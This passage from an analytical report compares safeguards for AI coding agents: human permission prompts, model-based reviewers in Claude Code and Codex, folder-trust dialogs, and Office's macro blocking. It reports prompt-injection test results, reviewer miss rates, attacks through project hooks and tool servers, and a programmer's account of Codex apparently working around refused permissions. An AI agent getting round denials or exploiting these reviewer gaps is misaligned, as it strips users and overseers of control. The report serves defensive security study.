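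When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs at this point because there was no user to ask, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now continues without the blocked action.

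Users can override many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but they have to name the dangerous detail. Writing "you can force-push" (overwrite a project's shared history) doesn't lift the block unless the user also names the branch. Users can also forbid actions in the conversation, for instance by writing "don't push". The reviewer finds that instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session, whereas a deny rule in the settings remains.

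### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex acts inside its sandbox without review, and a separate agent judges only its requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and sent the other 720 to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests.

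Auto-review reads more than Claude Code's reviewer does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically gets the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results along with the user's messages, and it can make its own read-only checks, so it can find out where "job abc123" came from. But it also sees any text an attacker has planted in those results. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a test that isolates how this difference in what the reviewer reads affects attacks.

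Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again. As in Claude Code, the agent may look for another route after a denial, which can unsettle people. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed a programmer who had refused several of Codex's requests while it was supposed to be asking permission. After a while it stopped asking and kept working. The programmer could not tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative or got round the refusals, but believed it had got round them.

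### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It infers that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate alone cannot prove it, because it also depends on how many requests deserved a refusal. The same applies to the 91% for User Account Control. Auto-review, which uses a model instead of a person, approved about 99% of the requests it received, so an approval rate can be high without boredom or reflex.

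Anthropic also compares the prompts with the dialog in which Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task. Users reject 39% of these plans, so the same people do push back when a dialog concerns something they have an opinion about. But a plan contains design choices, and rejecting one is the normal way to ask for a different one. Objecting to a database layout doesn't show that a user would notice a dangerous command, and there is no reason to think that 39% of commands deserve refusal.

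Programmers report that they check some requests more carefully than others. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time, and one interviewee "stopped caring" once the requests all looked similar.

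These volunteers were describing their own behavior, so the real level of care is probably lower. Saving attention for requests that look risky is reasonable as long as the risky ones do look risky. An experiment would be needed to find out whether people catch the risky requests.

### One dangerous command each for 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran such an experiment through a research company, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the experiment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The company recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran in either case.

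The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Given the same commands, auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their check to auto mode's would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

People also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation and fits the experiments on warnings, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start. Even when they had seen few prompts, five out of six testers approved the dangerous command, so habituation is not the main problem.

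The result does not show how often programmers would approve disastrous commands on their own machines. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that a research company would not let them break anything. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful or more eager to finish the task. Anthropic, which sells auto mode and commissioned the test, does not report how many harmless commands each side refused, even though a reviewer could have scored 100% by blocking everything.

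Still, people would have to do more than six times better on real projects to match the model, and the test setting alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The test is good evidence that a typical person clicking through a typical session is a weak safeguard, but it is much weaker evidence about an engineer who stops to study one command aimed at a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

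Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026 and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode. They may well keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make it look worse even if they reviewed actions carefully.

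### The model reviewer's own mistakes

The 17% miss rate from March is based on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had overreached while working for Anthropic's employees, of which the reviewer missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, even if the 52 were typical. The 0.4% false alarm rate is much more certain because it is based on 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Anthropic also tested the reviewer on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and it missed 5.7%.

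In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a project) as permission to force-push, or stretched a user's earlier approval of something similar to cover the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. People make this mistake too, but in a model reviewer it follows from the design, because the more weight the reviewer gives to the user's wishes, the more it can read into a vague sentence.

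Anthropic called 17% a substantial improvement for anyone who had switched the checks off and "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action. The later test with 1,053 testers suggests that few people review every action carefully.

Newer figures look better, though they measure different things. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a project was public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

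Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against several models. With auto mode on, none succeeded against any of three Claude models. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% of attempts did. This difference can't simply be credited to the reviewers, because the same attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks switched off. Against the OpenAI model with full access, 19.03% succeeded, so Auto-review stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test is therefore good evidence of how well Auto-review works but weak evidence about auto mode, which had almost no successful attacks to stop. Anthropic commissioned the test and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

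Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's own tests, which used artificial cases, auto-review denied 90.3% of overreaching actions. It also denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when the attacker wanted to run code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when the test included deletion and tampering. They say auto-review allowed the remaining actions mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed.

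### Rules that people write in advance

People may be poor at judging one request after another, and might do better to decide once, calmly, before the agent starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant handled email, a trip to the airport and the paperwork afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

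The first group had to approve each action. For the second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the user. The third group first wrote four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Group | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
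| Approval of every action (34 people) | 59.6% | 18.0 | 40.3% |
| Review by a model first (44 people) | 53.9% | 10.0 | 46.1% |
| Rules written in advance (35 people) | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

The people with rules did worst. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those with a model's help. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

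The rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule postpones the decision to a prompt, which the rules were meant to replace. Some of this caution was sensible, since a "never" on spending would also have blocked the ride to the airport. But people could not know in advance which requests would come, and 23 of 35 chose "ask" for private information even though every action that touched it was overreach.

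It is harder to explain why the people with rules approved so much more often when prompted. The strictest people may have chosen "never" and so dropped out of the count, leaving the more permissive ones. This can explain at most part of the difference, because 31 of the 35 still got a prompt for the $12 travel insurance, and 19 approved it. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would be 54%, against 35% in the group that decided on every action one by one. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel that they had already been careful, but Yan's data are not enough to tell.

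The two studies do not conflict on people versus models, because Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the user, not block it. It referred all seven overreaching actions, and people then approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the eleven necessary actions. Seven actions, each judged once, are far too few to measure a model's accuracy, but they show that a good reviewer loses much of its value when a person at a prompt makes the final decision. Removing eight harmless prompts out of 18 did not make people noticeably stricter about the other ten.

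People blocked 60% of the overreaching requests in Yan's study, but only 13.6% of the bad requests in Anthropic's. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient. The session was short, and more than a third of the requests were overreach, so refusing was routine. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among dozens, and it was written as a command. Some of what Yan counted as overreach was also fairly welcome. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which was harmless but not part of the task. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the overreach.

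All three of Yan's groups reported feeling in control, even the group that allowed most of the overreach. Anthropic decided in October 2026 to make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, so the question of whether users who feel in control actually stop overreach now applies to people much like Yan's participants.

### Predicting the user's answer

A system could instead learn from a user's past answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people whether they would let an assistant share particular data in imagined situations, such as giving card details to a travel service. They trained a system to predict each person's answers from that person's other answers and those of people with similar preferences.

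The system predicted users' decisions correctly 85.1% of the time. Always answering "yes" would have been right 69% of the time, because participants allowed that share of requests. With no history of a user's decisions, the system's accuracy was 66.9%, but answers to between one and four queries raised it by 10.8 percentage points. When Wu and colleagues kept only the predictions the system was most confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only 25.9% of requests, and the user had to answer the rest.

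False grants are the errors that matter most. In 15.2% of the cases where a person had refused to share something, the system would have shared it anyway. The data were also favourable, since Wu and colleagues counted only firm answers ("always" or "never") given outside the pressure of real work. A deployed system might have to learn from clicks on prompts. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating those clicks as preferences, because people also click "allow" when they are tired or late. A system trained on the clicks behind the 97% approval rate would learn to approve nearly everything.

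### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

The published rates are easier to compare when applied to the same work. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions that run | Ordinary actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, as in Anthropic's test | 1.4 | 8.6 | 300 |
| A person, as in Yan's experiment | 6.0 | 4.0 | 589 |
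| Claude Code's auto mode | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |
| Codex's Auto-review | 9.0 | 1.0 | 6 |

The first two rows assume that the person answers all 10,000 prompts. The first uses the 13.6% from Anthropic's testers and the 3% of prompts that Claude Code's users refuse. The second uses the 59.6% of overreach that Yan's participants blocked and the 5.9% of necessary actions they refused. The auto mode row uses the March figures, 83% caught and 0.4% of ordinary actions blocked. For Codex, 720 actions leave the sandbox, including all ten dangerous ones. The reviewer stops 90.3% of the dangerous ones and 0.9% of the other 710.

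The last two rows can't be compared, because OpenAI tested artificial cases and Anthropic tested real ones. The Codex row also depends heavily on how many of the ten actions do their damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check them. If five do, for example by overwriting unsaved work in the project, 5.5 dangerous actions run instead of one.

The gap between people and models is more informative, though it probably makes people look better than they would be in practice. Yan's participants took about eight seconds over each action, and at that pace 10,000 prompts would take 22 hours. Nobody would keep up even a 13.6% catch rate for that long. At the 5% catch rate that Anthropic measured late in a session, a person would stop one dangerous action in every 20,000 prompts.

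About 40 out of 48 blocks by auto mode would be false alarms. This matters less than it would with a person, because the agent usually tries another way.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the dangerous actions are separate accidents, each with its own chance of being caught. An attacker who finds a request that the reviewer accepts can send it again, and all ten may then get through. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect reviewers of this kind ever to provide deterministic guarantees.

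## Trusting a whole project folder once

An allow rule for one kind of command is a small standing permission. Software makers also offer much larger ones, which can cover a document, or a folder and anything added to it later.

When users approve a single action, they judge something that already exists, such as a command on the screen, but a standing grant requires them to predict what files and commands they have not seen will do. The grant spares them most of the prompts that wear down their attention, and they may think harder about one decision than about the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. But a mistaken grant can keep doing harm until somebody withdraws it.

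### Office's trusted documents and locations

When a user clicks "Enable Content", Office adds the file to that user's Trusted Documents. The trust applies to the file at its current location rather than to the macros the user approved, so if a colleague later adds a new macro, Office runs it without a warning. Office does show the warning again if the user moves the file to another folder, even if the file hasn't changed.

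A Trusted Location in Office covers a whole folder. A company might keep its invoice templates in one so that staff never see a macro warning for them. Office then runs the macros in any document in that folder, whoever wrote it, so safety depends on who can save files there. By default, Office does not accept network folders as Trusted Locations, since many people may be able to write to them.

Both features make macro warnings rarer, which should help people take the remaining ones seriously. They also give attackers another way in, because macros in a file saved to a trusted folder run without a click to enable them.

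### One question in place of many

Until 2021, Visual Studio Code handled risky features one at a time, as its team described in a blog post that July. The extension for Jupyter notebooks, which mix text with runnable code, had its own warning, and so did the extension for ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript for mistakes and could run as soon as a folder loaded. Each newly discovered danger brought another prompt, worded slightly differently, and no answer applied to the whole project.

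Workspace Trust replaced these prompts with a single question about whether the user trusts whoever wrote the files in the folder. The team asked about authors because the user may know whether the code came from their employer or a stranger, which is information the editor doesn't have.

The team first tested versions that opened new folders with risky features off, showed a small security icon, and requested trust only when a feature needed it. People ignored the notification. In user studies, they assumed they had broken something and spent their time trying to fix it. Microsoft therefore released a large dialog that appeared as soon as someone opened a new folder.

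A user who answers no gets Restricted Mode, in which they can still read and edit the code. According to Visual Studio Code's current documentation, this mode disables or limits agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, the project's settings, and extensions. The terminal is included because some command shells automatically run scripts they find in the current folder. Extensions stay off unless their makers have declared that they can work safely in this mode. Restricted Mode cannot stop a malicious extension that the user has already installed.

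One click on "Trust" turns all of this back on, for the folder and all its subfolders. Users can exempt the terminal or a particular extension from Restricted Mode in the settings, but they can't trust a folder for only some features, so someone who only wants to run the debugger also allows the project's tasks.

The editor stores the trusted folder's path, and users can trust a parent folder to cover every project inside it. Dias, who wrote the blog post, kept Microsoft's code in one trusted folder and everything else in a "scratch" folder, where each project required a separate trust decision. This works well for people who sort projects before opening them.

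Others found the dialog useless. Hafer (2021), a developer with 213 projects in one folder, complained that it was training people to click "yes" over and over. Worse, the editor then treated each click as a considered judgement, even though Hafer only wanted to open some files. Hafer could have ended the interruptions by trusting the parent folder once, but the editor would then also have trusted any stranger's project that Hafer later copied there.

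Hafer advised turning off the dialog at startup, which makes new folders open in Restricted Mode, and Dias used the same setting. Five years later, in June, Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026) announced that new folders now open in Restricted Mode by default, with a banner from which the user can grant trust after looking around. Microsoft also removed a "Trust Parent" button because people could easily click it by mistake and trust far more than they intended. Users can still add a parent folder to the trusted list by hand. Zed, another code editor, has also made restricted mode its default for new projects.

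### What the same click means for an agent

Coding agents have added to the things a project can start, including hooks and tool servers. A hook is a command that runs automatically at a set point, such as the beginning of a session. A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra abilities, such as searching a database, usually through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some tool servers run on remote computers, but a local one is an ordinary program on the user's machine.

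Teams define hooks and tool servers in the project's settings files so that everyone who copies the project gets the same setup. A stranger's project can define them too. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that a project's tool servers can start without a separate prompt once the user trusts the folder, and advises people to read the commands that start the servers before doing so.

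An attack through these files does not need to fool the model, because the software around the agent starts the program itself, perhaps before the user has typed anything. The model reviewers in Claude Code and Codex judge an agent's tool calls, so they don't check programs started this way.

Attackers already exploit folder trust. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to copy and trust malicious projects, and Visual Studio Code then ran tasks from them. In another case, three malicious packages added hooks to projects, and Claude Code ran those hooks each time someone reopened an affected project.

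### Four agents with the same convention

*TrustFall* (Utevsky, 2026), a report for the security company Adversa AI, compared four command-line agents: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, a malicious project could start its own tool server as soon as the user accepted the trust dialog. The server ran outside any sandbox, with all the user's rights. All four dialogs preselected "Trust", so the user only had to press Enter to accept.

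The dialogs differed in how much they showed the user. Gemini CLI listed the project's tool servers by name. Cursor CLI warned about the servers but did not list them, while Claude Code and Copilot CLI only asked whether the user trusted the folder. Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog had warned that the project's server file could run code, and had let the user trust the folder while leaving the servers off.

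Anthropic declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability. Its security team replied that the trust dialog is the boundary, and that a user who accepts it consents to the project's entire configuration. Under this definition, code breaches the boundary only if it runs before the user answers.

Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there but denies that the user's consent is informed. According to the dialog, Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here", but a tool server can also read passwords and other projects elsewhere on the machine. The objection is strong because even a user who read every word would have underestimated what they were allowing.

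Utevsky also points to an inconsistency in Claude Code's warnings. If a project tries to switch off permission checks, Claude Code shows a red warning with "No, exit" preselected, but it showed no such warning when a project approved its own tool servers. Anthropic answered that the two settings act on different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional defence. Utevsky calls the servers strictly more dangerous than switching off the checks. That slightly overstates the difference, since an agent without permission checks can also run commands with the user's full rights. But the servers are a more immediate danger because they start without any action by the model, so it is hard to see why they should get the weaker warning.

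Utevsky tested the other three agents only after Anthropic replied. Utevsky found the same behaviour in all three and treated it as a shared convention rather than a flaw to report to each company, so *TrustFall* includes no response from Google, Cursor or GitHub.

Anthropic has fixed flaws that let a project act before the user agreed to trust it. In October 2025 it patched one, reported by Check Point Research, that let a project's tool servers start before the trust dialog appeared. In January 2026 it stopped projects from redirecting Claude Code's traffic to an attacker, and in March 2026 it fixed a flaw that let a project's settings skip the dialog altogether. Utevsky complains that Anthropic repaired each setting separately without reviewing which settings a project should control at all.

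Anthropic has since changed Claude Code's documentation, and possibly its protections. In November 2026, Anthropic described a separate approval prompt for a project's tool servers in interactive sessions. Anthropic's guide to MCP says that a copied project cannot approve its own servers while the folder is untrusted. That restriction does not resolve Utevsky's case, because the user there has just trusted the folder.

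Gemini CLI's dialog now covers more than tool servers. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, the program first scans a folder and lists its hooks, servers, skills (packaged instructions for an agent) and custom commands. It also flags settings that would approve tools automatically or disable the sandbox. However, the feature is off by default according to the same page, so users who keep the default settings would never see this list.

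According to GitHub, Copilot CLI users can trust a directory for one session or for all future ones, and either choice covers everything inside the directory. Refusing ends the session, so anyone who wants to use the agent has to agree.

### Hooks behind a second question

Codex requires users to trust hooks separately from the project folder. Datadog reports that since version 0.129.0 Codex has computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of each hook's exact definition. The user must review and trust that definition before the hook can run, and Codex asks again if it changes. Hooks that an organisation manages centrally are exempt.

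The fingerprint covers the definition but not the files it refers to. If a hook runs a script called `check.py`, an attacker who can edit the script can change what the hook does without changing the fingerprint. Datadog also looked for ways to run code without any hook and found that Codex would start a project's local tool server once the user had trusted the folder, with no second review. In Claude Code, a project's settings could make the startup checks run a file from the project instead of a standard tool. Neither route required the model to reply or the user to approve a command.

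Datadog treats these results as consequences of trusting a project and recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without passwords. It sells products that monitor coding agents, so it benefits when people worry about this, but its tests support the advice. A reviewer has to find every place where a project can influence what runs, because an attacker can use any one that the reviewer misses.

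### Cursor's missing question

Cursor, a code editor built on Visual Studio Code, includes Workspace Trust but ships with it turned off. According to Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch*, someone raised the problem publicly in November 2023, and the maintainer replied that users could enable the setting themselves. The Hacker News (2025) reported a similar warning from Oasis Security, which found that a malicious project's task could run as soon as a developer opened the folder.

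The setting was still off by default in September 2026. Cursor's *Agent Security* says this is because Restricted Mode breaks AI features, and recommends opening untrusted projects in a basic text editor. The reason is accurate, and Visual Studio Code also disables agents until the user trusts the folder. But the recommendation helps only people who already know that a project is untrustworthy and that opening it in Cursor is dangerous. Users who don't know this see no prompt that might make them stop.

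Cursor does ask for separate approval before connecting to tool servers or letting an agent change configuration files. An earlier flaw shows why agents should not edit those files freely. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-48124*, versions before 3.0.0 could run hooks from a project settings file without dedicated approval, even if the agent had created the file. A prompt injection could therefore have used a single edit to make a command run every time the agent finished a turn.

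### Who is responsible for a bad click

In January 2026, Jamf Threat Labs described attackers who hid commands in Visual Studio Code tasks, often in projects they sent to people as part of a fake job application. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* covers the long online argument that followed. Daniel Imms, a developer on the Visual Studio Code team, argued that running code from a project is part of the editor's purpose because features such as testing and code completion depend on it. Imms also said that users see a large warning, and that at some point "it's really on the user" to stop saying they trust things they don't.

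Critics replied that the warning that the editor "may automatically execute files" read like boilerplate. One commenter had used the program for years and still did not know exactly what Restricted Mode meant. A researcher wanted a specific warning whenever a project contained a tasks file. Imms answered that the editor's core cannot determine everything that trust enables, because extensions may also act on a project's files. The team had considered giving more detail but decided it would be too much information.

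Gemini CLI shows that a program can at least list the dangerous settings it knows about. Datadog's results support Imms's point that the list will be incomplete, so a user who sees two harmless hooks might wrongly conclude that nothing else will run. Still, a dialog can name the known items and add that other code may run, which gives a careful user something to check.

Imms's explanation also weakens the case for blaming users. If the editor's makers cannot determine what a click will allow, the person clicking can't either. The question about authors is easier to answer, but an honest answer can still be wrong. A job applicant may trust the company that sent the assignment without knowing that the company is fake.

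Imms agreed to pass on suggestions, and the team planned to turn off automatic tasks by default. But Imms highly doubted that the editor would ever open everything in Restricted Mode, because that would confuse people. Microsoft made almost exactly that change for new folders five months later.

The new default improves on the old dialog because people can look at a project before they decide whether to trust it. It still may not stop many people from trusting the folder. In the 2021 tests, people in a restricted editor thought it was broken. The banner is more visible than the old icon, but the missing features are still a strong reason to trust the folder. Anyone who opened it to use an agent will run into those missing features almost immediately. Microsoft's release notes include no figures on how many people leave a new folder restricted.

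### When a trusted project changes

Suppose a developer trusts a harmless project, and an update a month later adds a malicious hook. Permission tied to the folder's path also covers the new hook, just as Office's Trusted Documents cover a macro added later. The malicious packages Datadog describes exploited this by adding hooks to projects that people already used.

Neither side has a good answer here. Imms's defence depends on a warning that the user saw before there was anything to warn about. The more detailed dialog that researchers want would have listed nothing dangerous, and would not have reappeared after the update.

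Codex's fingerprint addresses this case, at least for changes to the hook's own definition. Claude Code seems to rely more on the user. It stores tool server approvals separately for each project, according to HostTracker, a website-monitoring company, and users must reset their earlier choices to approve a server again after a change. For anything covered only by trust in the folder, the user would have to inspect the settings files after each update.

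### When a trusted author's account is stolen

Visual Studio Code's documentation suggests that projects from well-known organisations on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, are usually safe to trust. This is sensible as a judgement of the organisations' intentions. But an attacker who steals the account of someone who can change the project can publish a malicious update from the same address and under the same name as the legitimate ones.

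In this case the user answered the question about authors correctly, so blaming them makes little sense. A prompt about the changed content would give them another chance to refuse, but the new hook would come from a source they have good reason to trust. Given the approval rates in the experiments on single actions, we have little reason to expect most people to refuse.

Signatures could show that an update was signed with a particular author's key, which would expose an impostor who had stolen only the author's password. They would not help if the attacker also had the key, or if the author had turned malicious. The remaining defense in those cases is to limit what even a trusted project may do.

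### When nobody is there to ask

Many software teams run agents on servers that automatically check each proposed change to a project. Some changes come from strangers. The server may hold passwords for publishing the finished software, and nobody is there to answer a trust dialog.

Anthropic documents that Claude Code skips the dialog in such runs. Utevsky tested the official tool for running Claude Code on GitHub's servers and found that it enabled a project's tool servers automatically. In a project set up for the test, a proposed change was enough to send the server's stored secrets to an outside address, and no one had consented to this if consent means accepting the dialog.

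Gemini CLI similarly trusted the folder automatically when it ran unattended, until Google changed this in April 2026. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the problem's severity 10.0, the maximum, though the entry also covers a second flaw in how the program restricted tools. With the trust feature enabled, Gemini CLI now stops with an error in an untrusted folder unless whoever set up the run explicitly told it to trust the folder.

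Google's approach is better because running a stranger's code now requires someone to choose it. But that choice is another standing grant. An engineer who adds the override to get the checks working again may have trusted every future proposal from every stranger just to clear an error message. Utevsky recommends running Claude Code unattended only on changes that a person has reviewed, and keeping valuable passwords off those servers. The second precaution still helps when the reviewer misses something.

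### Path, author, content or capability

Attaching trust to a **path** requires the least effort from the user. Hafer could have covered 213 projects with one click. Software can also enforce it reliably, because it only has to compare two paths, without judging anybody. But a path doesn't show what is in the folder. Designers can reduce the damage by not remembering trust for very broad locations. Claude Code, for example, keeps trust in a user's home directory for the current session only.

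Trust in an **author** comes closest to how people think. Visual Studio Code prompts users about authors but records trust in a folder, so the answer also covers files that other people add later. A system that tracked trust by author would need a signature on each change and a way to withdraw trust from a stolen key. Large projects also have hundreds of contributors, and a user could hardly judge each one.

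If the grant covers only the exact content a user approved, any update needs a new approval, so users see more prompts. Suppose one in five of Hafer's projects defined hooks or tool servers, and each definition changed twice a year. That would produce about 85 prompts a year instead of one, which may be bearable. Covering every file a hook could run would close the gap Datadog found, but people working on a busy project might then see several prompts a day and would soon approve them out of habit.

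A grant limited by **capability** allows some effects and not others, whatever the project contains. Codex does this in part. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex ignores certain settings even in a trusted project, including those that would redirect the user's credentials or change which company's model it contacts. Users can still change these in their own settings, outside the project. Utevsky recommends treating the settings that approve tool servers the same way. Teams would lose some convenience, since each member would have to enable the shared servers once.

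The designers also have to list the dangerous capabilities correctly, and Datadog doubts that anyone can name every setting that might cause code to run. Allowing a project only a short list of actions is therefore safer than trying to list everything to block. This approach will sometimes block legitimate projects, and their users will then have to add permissions themselves.

It is probably best to combine several kinds of permission. Trusting a folder by its path is enough for opening it and letting an agent edit its files. The tool should ask separately about anything that starts automatically, with "no" preselected, and tie the answer to that item's exact definition. Access to passwords or to files outside the project should come from the user's own settings, so that no update can grant it. An unattended run should get only the access its operator would give the least trusted person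 who can submit a change.

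## Marking where a file came from and blocking by default

Visual Studio Code has no record of who wrote the files in a folder, so it has to ask the user. Windows often has more information, because the browser or email program that saves a file can record where it came from. Other programs can then use that record later without asking anybody.

A provenance mark, such as the Mark of the Web in Windows, is a label that records where data came from. Since 2022, Office has used the Mark of the Web to block macros that people could previously enable with one click. Soon afterwards, criminals almost stopped sending macros, but they found other ways to get malware onto computers, so it is hard to tell how much harm the block prevented.

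### How Windows writes, reads and loses the mark

MITRE's *Mark-of-the-Web Bypass* describes the mark as a hidden stream of data attached to a file. NTFS, the usual Windows file system, stores such streams alongside a file's visible contents. The mark's main entry is a number for where the file came from: 0 for the computer itself, 1 for the local network, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. By default, Windows marks only files from the last two, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. The mark can also include the file's web address, as Vumetric's *Microsoft fixes MoTW zero-day used to drop malware via ISO files* (2022) explains.

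Several programs check for the mark. Word opens marked documents in Protected View. Red Canary's *Mark-of-the-Web Bypass* notes that the mark also lets SmartScreen, Microsoft's filter for dangerous downloads, inspect a file more closely.

All this depends on a program marking the file in time. text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web* (2022), a blog post for programmers, warns that a program may save a download, close the file and only then mark it. In between, another program can open the file as if it were local. Windows also stores its earlier results about where files came from, so if a program writes the mark directly, Windows may keep treating the file as local.

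A file can also lose its mark or never get one. FAT32, an older file system still found on some memory sticks, can't store the mark. Users can remove the mark by ticking "Unblock" in the file's properties. Files that OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, syncs to a computer don't get a mark.

The mark therefore records the route a file took rather than who wrote it. A colleague's spreadsheet gets a mark if the user downloads it from an email, but not if it arrives through a synced folder. A malicious spreadsheet that an intruder has put in that folder also arrives unmarked.

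### What Office checks before it runs a macro

Microsoft sets out what Office does when someone opens a marked file that contains macros. In the subscription version, the checks run in this order, and Office stops at the first one that applies:

1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, the macros run.
2. If the macros have a digital signature from a publisher the computer trusts, they run.
3. If the organisation has set a policy for such macros, Office follows it.
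4. If the user clicked "Enable Content" for this file before the 2022 change, the macros run.
5. Otherwise, Office blocks the macros.

Only the last step is new. Office used to show a bar with an "Enable Content" button at this point. Now it shows a "SECURITY RISK" banner whose only button, "Learn More", opens an article. To run the macros anyway, users have to find the file in its folder, open its properties and tick "Unblock". A lure that tells people to click "Enable Content" now refers to a button they can't see.

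Several of the exceptions are broad, standing grants. Trusting a publisher allows every macro signed with the same certificate, and the setting applies to all of Windows. The fourth check also leaves old mistakes in effect. Someone who enabled macros in a fake invoice in 2021 and kept the file could still run them, unless a policy forbids it.

Office applies these checks only to marked files, so the block depends on the mark being present. Office treats unmarked files as it did before, so the user may still see the old button.

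### A rollout with a retreat in the middle

Before 2022, companies could already block macros in files marked as coming from the internet, but an administrator had to turn the policy on. In 2022, Microsoft made blocking the default for everyone who had never changed the setting.

In October 2021 Microsoft announced that it would disable Excel 4.0 macros, which use an older language found only in Excel. In February 2022 it announced the block on macros in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), the main macro language in Office. A preview version of Office began to receive the VBA block on April 12.

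In early July, Microsoft withdrew the block, citing user feedback, and said the withdrawal was temporary. Ducklin (2022), in *That didn't last!*, concluded that many companies relied on macros from potentially risky sources and weren't ready to change how they worked. Microsoft never disclosed the complaints. But when it resumed the rollout on July 27, it pointed to clearer instructions for files on SharePoint (its file-sharing service for companies) and network drives (Computer Weekly, *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite*, 2022). This suggests that Office had been blocking files from companies' own servers. It can still do so, for example when staff reach a server by its numerical address, which Windows may not recognise as internal.

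Companies on slower update schedules got the block in October 2022 or January 2023. Microsoft extended it to Publisher in February 2023 and to Project in August 2024. The block doesn't apply to Office on Macs, phones or the web.

### What happened to macros

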